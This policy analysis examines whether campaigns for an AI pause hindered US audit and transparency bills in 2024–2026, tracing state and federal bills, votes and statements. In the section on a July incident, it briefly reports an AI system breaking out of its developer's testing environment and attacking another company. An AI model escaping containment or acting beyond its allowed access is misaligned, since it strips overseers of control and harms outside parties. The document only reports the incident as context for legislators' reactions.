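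Cutting ties with one person doesn't remove him from the wider movement. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) later listed Sherman's organization, GuardRail Now, among the declaration's signatories, alongside Fathom and the unions. A large alliance with an open list of supporters can't check everyone as carefully as an employer can, and an opponent can use a single embarrassing name to attack the whole alliance.

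Unions, clergy and members of Congress still joined the Assembly five months after the April attack. Some potential allies may have stayed away without saying so, but the people most exposed to criticism came. They might have reacted differently if the attacker had been a leader of a member group, or if someone had died.

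## What happened to AI bills after pause demands were refused

If a refused demand for a pause makes weaker AI bills harder to pass, the bills of the past few years should show signs of it. Opponents of weaker bills would cite the pause demand as a reason to reject them, moderates would distance themselves from it, and the weaker bills would lose sponsors or stall.

Each of these signs can mislead. A moderate may condemn a pause to win support for her own bill, and most bills stall regardless of what others ask for. Opponents' stated reasons are more useful, although a legislator who fears a halt may cite concerns about startups instead. The refusals so far have also not been very firm. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI down and committees did not act on the pause bills, but neither chamber of Congress appears to have held a roll-call vote on a pause as of early December 2026.

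### California's two attempts

In August 2024, 17 months after the Future of Life Institute's letter, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

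Governor Gavin Newsom's message vetoing California's SB 1047 did not mention a pause. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and he warned that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Other opponents mostly argued that the bill would hurt startups and people who publish models for anyone to download.

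Some opponents called the bill's backers "doomers", but this is weak evidence that the pause demand hurt the bill, because a person can fear extinction from AI and want only audits. Opponents could have tied the bill to the pause, since Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had both signed the 2023 letter calling for one and then endorsed the bill.

Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It left out the earlier bill's compulsory audits and shutdown requirement. Newsom signed it a year to the day after his veto. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 selects models by the computing power used to train them, so Newsom's complaint about size can't have been decisive.

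Here the same legislator dropped the audits, took the milder bill to the same governor and won, much as bargaining models predict. However, SB 1047 was itself a moderate demand, so the episode is better evidence of how one set of rules can follow another than of how a demand for a pause affects either.

Newsom's position on outside checks has since changed. In September 2026 he signed an executive order to speed up a California law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, the Associated Press reported. By then campaigners had been asking for a pause for three and a half years.

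### The bills before Congress in 2026

Congress received two pause demands in 2026, and several smaller proposals before, between and after them.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium (March) | Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez | No new or upgraded AI data centers until Congress has passed safeguards | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (June) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports, a three-year override of state laws on AI development, and programs for research and workers | Split into separate bills |
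| AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917 (July) | Lieu | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the government can order them to | Not enacted, and Lieu plans to push for it |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) | Obernolte, Trahan and four others at first | Safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 (September) | Sanders, Casar | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause until a new department has set rules | In committee, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it |

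The FRONTIER Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with stricter requirements for developers with higher revenue and AI spending. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier with access to its unredacted records at any time.

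If the verifier found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary could then suspend work on the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one, and could renew a full order only by making a new finding. A developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

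The clause would also be the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophe, so it limits pauses as well as allowing them.

The ban bill goes much further. Its pause would start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until the new department was fully staffed and had written its rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or release one that was not already public. People who recklessly broke some of the bill's provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar also proposed what they call a "corporate death penalty".

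The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A similar requirement in California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, but the idea had reached Congress two years later.

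### Senators and the data center moratorium

Moderate senators defined themselves against the data center moratorium. Leicht pointed out that Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours. Whether the moratorium blocked other demands depends on what those lawmakers then did about smaller measures.

In July 2026, four months after the moratorium, Warner introduced a bill that would make data centers disclose their emissions, energy use and water use, and would tie their tax benefits to efficiency standards. The same month he published a broad AI framework, part of which would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, lead a process for testing and verifying AI models.

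Warner may have planned all this before he heard of the moratorium. But attacking it clearly did not commit him to opposing lesser rules, and it may have made his own easier to defend. He is only one senator, though, and probably more interested in regulating technology than most of his colleagues.

Other smaller measures on data centers followed the moratorium. In April Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, introduced a bill to make data centers pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure they need. In September Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, and others introduced a bill that would direct federal regulators to protect electricity customers from the costs data centers impose. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance that bill, according to Crowell & Moring.

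This is the best result that any smaller measure competing with a pause demand has had in Congress. It should be discounted somewhat because the bill also changes federal permitting, and some senators may have voted for it because they want to build more quickly. The election six days earlier probably mattered too. Voters had just passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centers, which would have worried senators of either party even if Sanders had never proposed a moratorium. Still, senators looking for an excuse to reject protections for electricity customers could have called the protections a step towards the moratorium, and at most 25 senators can have rejected them for that reason.

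### Why the June draft met opposition

Obernolte and Trahan published the 269-page Great American AI Act on 4 June, less than three months after the moratorium reached Congress. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and let licensed verifiers check their compliance twice a year. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

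The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If asking for a pause blocks other policy demands, the effect should have shown up here, because the audit bill appeared soon after a pause demand was refused.

The objections were about preemption, since the draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, told MeriTalk that her federation would applaud a serious effort to regulate dangerous AI but could not accept "any attempt to tie the hands of states". In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "Hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry.

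Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, had begun running ads in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state laws struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

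Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the draft, though he liked its bipartisanship and its attention to catastrophic risk. He told Roll Call that a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts". NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the general effort but disliked what it called an aggressive auditing regime, because audits could expose trade secrets. Neither blamed the moratorium or said that audits would lead to a pause.

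These statements are limited as a test of the blocking claim because most came from people who want AI regulation, and the claim is mainly about legislators who are wary of it. A Republican who worried that audits would lead to a halt could have ignored a draft that was already in trouble. NetChoice comes closest to such a skeptic here, but it had more ordinary reasons to dislike audits.

The dispute over preemption also predates Sanders's moratorium proposal. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a freeze on state AI laws, and that December Trump signed an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court. Obernolte and Trahan would have faced this dispute even without Sanders's proposal.

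### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors split the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They had narrowed its preemption clause so that it would override only state laws on catastrophic risk that require developers to publish information, undergo audits or report incidents. States would keep their rules on how people use AI and laws protecting children.

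Five days later Trahan's office collected favorable reactions in *What They're Saying*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he thought passing it would be difficult. Leicht, who four months earlier had warned that a pause campaign could spoil the politics of AI, thought this audit bill was good and "actually worth going for". A sponsor's office chooses the friendliest quotations, but several of these people had criticized the June draft and said they changed their minds mostly because of the narrower preemption and stronger audits.

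ARI was only partly satisfied. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson pointed out that the override of state laws would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for licensed auditors would take years to develop. Developers would also decide whether to release a risky model, unless the government stepped in. ARI wanted more regulation than the sponsors were offering, and its complaint is not evidence that talk of a pause had scared people away from audits.

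The FRONTIER Act also gained cosponsors around the time the superintelligence ban appeared. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a legislative tracking page, listed Obernolte and five cosponsors in early September. By 18 November it had 11, from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. Some of the six newcomers may have joined before Sanders and Casar unveiled the ban on 23 September. But if the ban had turned lawmakers against audits, some of the original cosponsors might have left and few others would have wanted to join.

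The ban did not compete with the audit bill, the FRONTIER Act, for committee time either. The House referred the ban to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, and the FRONTIER Act to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Both bills would eventually compete for time on the House floor.

Even so, the audit bill stalled. In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined package that could get a floor vote in December, but no report of a hearing had appeared by early December. On its face, this fits the claim that asking for a pause blocks other policy demands.

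But eleven other bills from the June draft, on subjects such as research, passed the House Science Committee in July. Saxena reported that none had reached the floor by mid-September. Hardly anyone would mistake a research program for a step towards a pause. Since these bills stalled too, we can infer little about why the controversial one did.

The election gave the sponsors another reason to wait. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so a Democrat who wanted stricter audits had little to gain from rushing a compromise through in December.

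Trahan used the time to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that replaces the override of state laws with "floor preemption", which overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Unions and ARI had asked for roughly this when they and others signed a letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, stating that federal law should be "a floor, not a ceiling".

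The new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, known as recursive self-improvement. Politico reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

Obernolte, the audit bill's chief Republican sponsor, may leave it. The known disagreement is over the bill's stricter text and state laws. He had said since July that he wanted a single national standard, and the new version no longer provides one. If he leaves, someone will probably still cite it as proof that the bill to ban superintelligence did harm, because his departure would come two months after that bill.

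### The Speaker's argument about China

In Congress, the best evidence for the claim that pause demands block other policies is still House Speaker Mike Johnson's response in September. On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked him to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. That week he cited competition with China as a reason to oppose both a moratorium and hurried regulation, which comes close to answering a request for rules by rejecting a pause.

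But the China argument does not depend on anyone having asked for a pause. In June, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used it to defend the Great American AI Act, a proposed federal law that includes audits. She said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty different state laws. Liccardo told Saxena that he kept hearing competition with China used as an argument against safety rules in general. Dropping the demand for a pause would not take the argument away from opponents who would have used it anyway.

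Nobody seems to have produced evidence that Johnson was open to audits before the pause bills arrived. Such evidence would suggest that the bills changed his position.

The sponsors of the audit bill also distanced themselves from slowing AI down. In the July announcement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Trahan said the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". She may have been contrasting audits with the moratorium to win support for them, as Leicht's hypothetical lawmaker would. But she had said much the same thing about the June draft, and politicians have long promised to protect innovation when regulating technology.

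### Requests to slow down

In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed a letter asking for the means to slow AI development rather than for an immediate halt. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of development, and for governments to cooperate. These proposals are closer to a conditional pause than to an ordinary audit, because they are meant to make stopping possible.

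Trump rejected the idea within days, saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The Associated Press noted that his resistance to oversight put him at odds with the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Several employees of leading AI companies went further than their colleagues had in July by endorsing the superintelligence ban. They included a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer.

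On 29 September, about two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, Trump signed an accord with six technology companies. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. This is the closest parallel in the AI record to the door-in-the-face experiments, since the heads of AI companies made a large request, the president refused it, and he then agreed to something smaller with some of the same companies.

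The resemblance may be accidental. Trump gave up very little in the accord, and it suited companies that wanted to look responsible without new legal duties. It was also much weaker than what the FRONTIER Act would require, so a legislator could treat it as a reason to do nothing more. People treated the green electricity nudge that way in the carbon tax experiments. The refusal of a slowdown evidently did not prevent a voluntary promise, but a compulsory audit is harder to win.

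Trump had rejected compulsory rules before these requests. Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release but provided for some national security measures, according to The Standard. Around the start of June, he had also signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. He accepted voluntary checks but not compulsory ones, and this position was roughly the same before and after the calls to slow down, so those calls explain little of it.

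### What the states did

Several states passed AI rules after the pause demands began. New York enacted its frontier safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, two months after the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence. Illinois has since enacted its own frontier safety law, SB 315, joining New York and California.

Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5, a broad AI law, in 2026, although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The group objected that the law risked "creating a fragmented regulatory environment", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The objection was again about differing state laws, not a pause.

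Utah's HB 286 was a modest bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and companies with popular chatbots to publish a plan for protecting children. It passed a House committee with no votes against it. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill went no further.

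That was a month before the data center moratorium reached Congress and seven months before the superintelligence ban. Sanders had called for a moratorium on building AI data centers in December 2025, so the White House could already have had a pause demand in mind. But Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that same month, which is a likelier reason for the administration to oppose a transparency bill from its own party. Proposing the bill did not hurt Fiefia with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5% to 30.5%. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to bring the bill back.

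The timing in Colorado fits the critics' argument better. On 14 May 2026, two months after the moratorium bill, Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's 2024 AI Act with a weaker one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. But xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, and those lawsuits are a more obvious reason for the rewrite than a data center bill in Washington.

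A proper comparison would need states that faced a pause demand and similar states that didn't. The 2026 record has no such comparison because the pause demands were national and every legislature could hear about them. Moderate rules passed in some states after pause demands and failed in at least one state before Congress had a pause bill. The known reasons for failure were White House pressure and lawsuits.

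### How much the July incident explains

The Hugging Face incident makes it much harder to tell how the pause demands affected the audit bill. News of the attack broke in the seven weeks between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act, while the sponsors were strengthening their text and critics were starting to accept it.

Houchin's statements show the change in a single legislator. In June she defended the draft by citing China and the danger of differing state laws. In July she said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". She had sponsored both versions, so her vote had not changed, but her stated reason had shifted from competition to accidents. The new reason could win over colleagues who had sponsored neither version.

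Her fellow sponsor Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation "a four-alarm fire". Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, whom Trahan's office quoted, thought the sponsors had plainly been watching the same news as everyone else. None of them credited the data center moratorium with anything.

The incident could also have hidden some harm from the pause demands. Suppose the demands lowered the audit bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points and the incident raised it by 20. The bill's chance would still rise by 10 points, and observers might conclude that the demands had done no damage. For the same reason, the growth in cosponsors is evidence against a blocking effect large enough to outweigh the effect of a frightening summer, but not against a smaller one.

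The incident may also have helped both demands. A legislator who learns that an AI system has attacked another company has a new reason to want audits and to consider a pause. If support for both rises together, the pause demand will seem to be helping the audit demand, even if the incident caused both increases.

### Company support and what it costs

Unlike a pause, audits also had support from OpenAI and other large developers that would be audited. A bill with that backing could gain sponsors in a year of pause campaigns even if the campaigns did nothing to help it.

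The industry was divided, however. NetChoice objected to the June draft's audits, and CCIA was not among the supporters of the July bill whom Trahan's office quoted. The largest developers can afford audits more easily than most companies, and some of them already face similar rules in California, New York and Illinois. The original FRONTIER Act would also have spared them further state audits.

Trahan's rewrite removes much of that benefit. If states could still pass stricter audit rules, a developer would have to satisfy the federal auditor and any further requirements California adopted. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, said at a conference on 1 December that preemption was "not really an objective" in itself and that companies wanted one consistent standard. A federal floor would not give them one. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied, in effect, that Congress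 could get consistency by matching the strongest state protections.

If companies support audits partly because they fear something harsher, they could lose interest once a superintelligence ban is defeated, as the biotechnology industry did with the narrow cloning law. That would be a blocking effect, but it would come from the companies' loss of interest rather than the pivotal legislator's opinion of campaigners. It can't be observed yet because the ban is still pending and Sanders intends to reintroduce it in January, as TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports.

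### The new Congress

In the midterms, voters elected supporters of both kinds of demand. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California and wants federal transparency rules, independently verified safety standards and fines. William Lawrence, who won in Michigan, had campaigned against local data centers and called for a pause on AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, a new senator from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, but his plan also includes an independent safety agency and mandatory reporting of security breaches.

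Some existing members of Congress also backed stronger restrictions. Ro Khanna, who in August had supported only a pause on data centers in three states, cosponsored the superintelligence ban and was planning his own bill against models capable of recursive self-improvement. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who helped introduce the ban, said a pause should be at the top of the Democratic agenda on the first day.

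None of this seems to have deterred people from supporting smaller measures so far. In November, Democrats and Republicans in the House formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members, plans to help write AI bills. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for compulsory incident reports, liability rules and government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. A business group's support for such a power suggests that the Overton window had widened, although the summer's incidents could have caused that without pause campaigners.

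Democratic control will make it easier to hold hearings and pass an audit bill in the House, but all 56 Democratic senators would still need four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto by Trump would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, even if every Democrat voted to override.

The deciding vote on a bill that Trump opposes therefore still belongs to a Republican, and a pause demand that excites Democrats could hurt audits if it drives away Republicans like Houchin. Floor preemption could also hurt audits. In 2027 the ban and the audit bill are likely to be before the same Congress from its first weeks, and Republicans who supported audits in July 2026 will have to decide whether to do so again. If they withdraw their support and cite state laws as the reason, that will not be evidence that pause demands block other policies. If they say they can no longer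 vote for audits because their colleagues want to stop AI altogether, critics of pause campaigns will have a clear case of blocking, which the record up to December 2026 does not contain.
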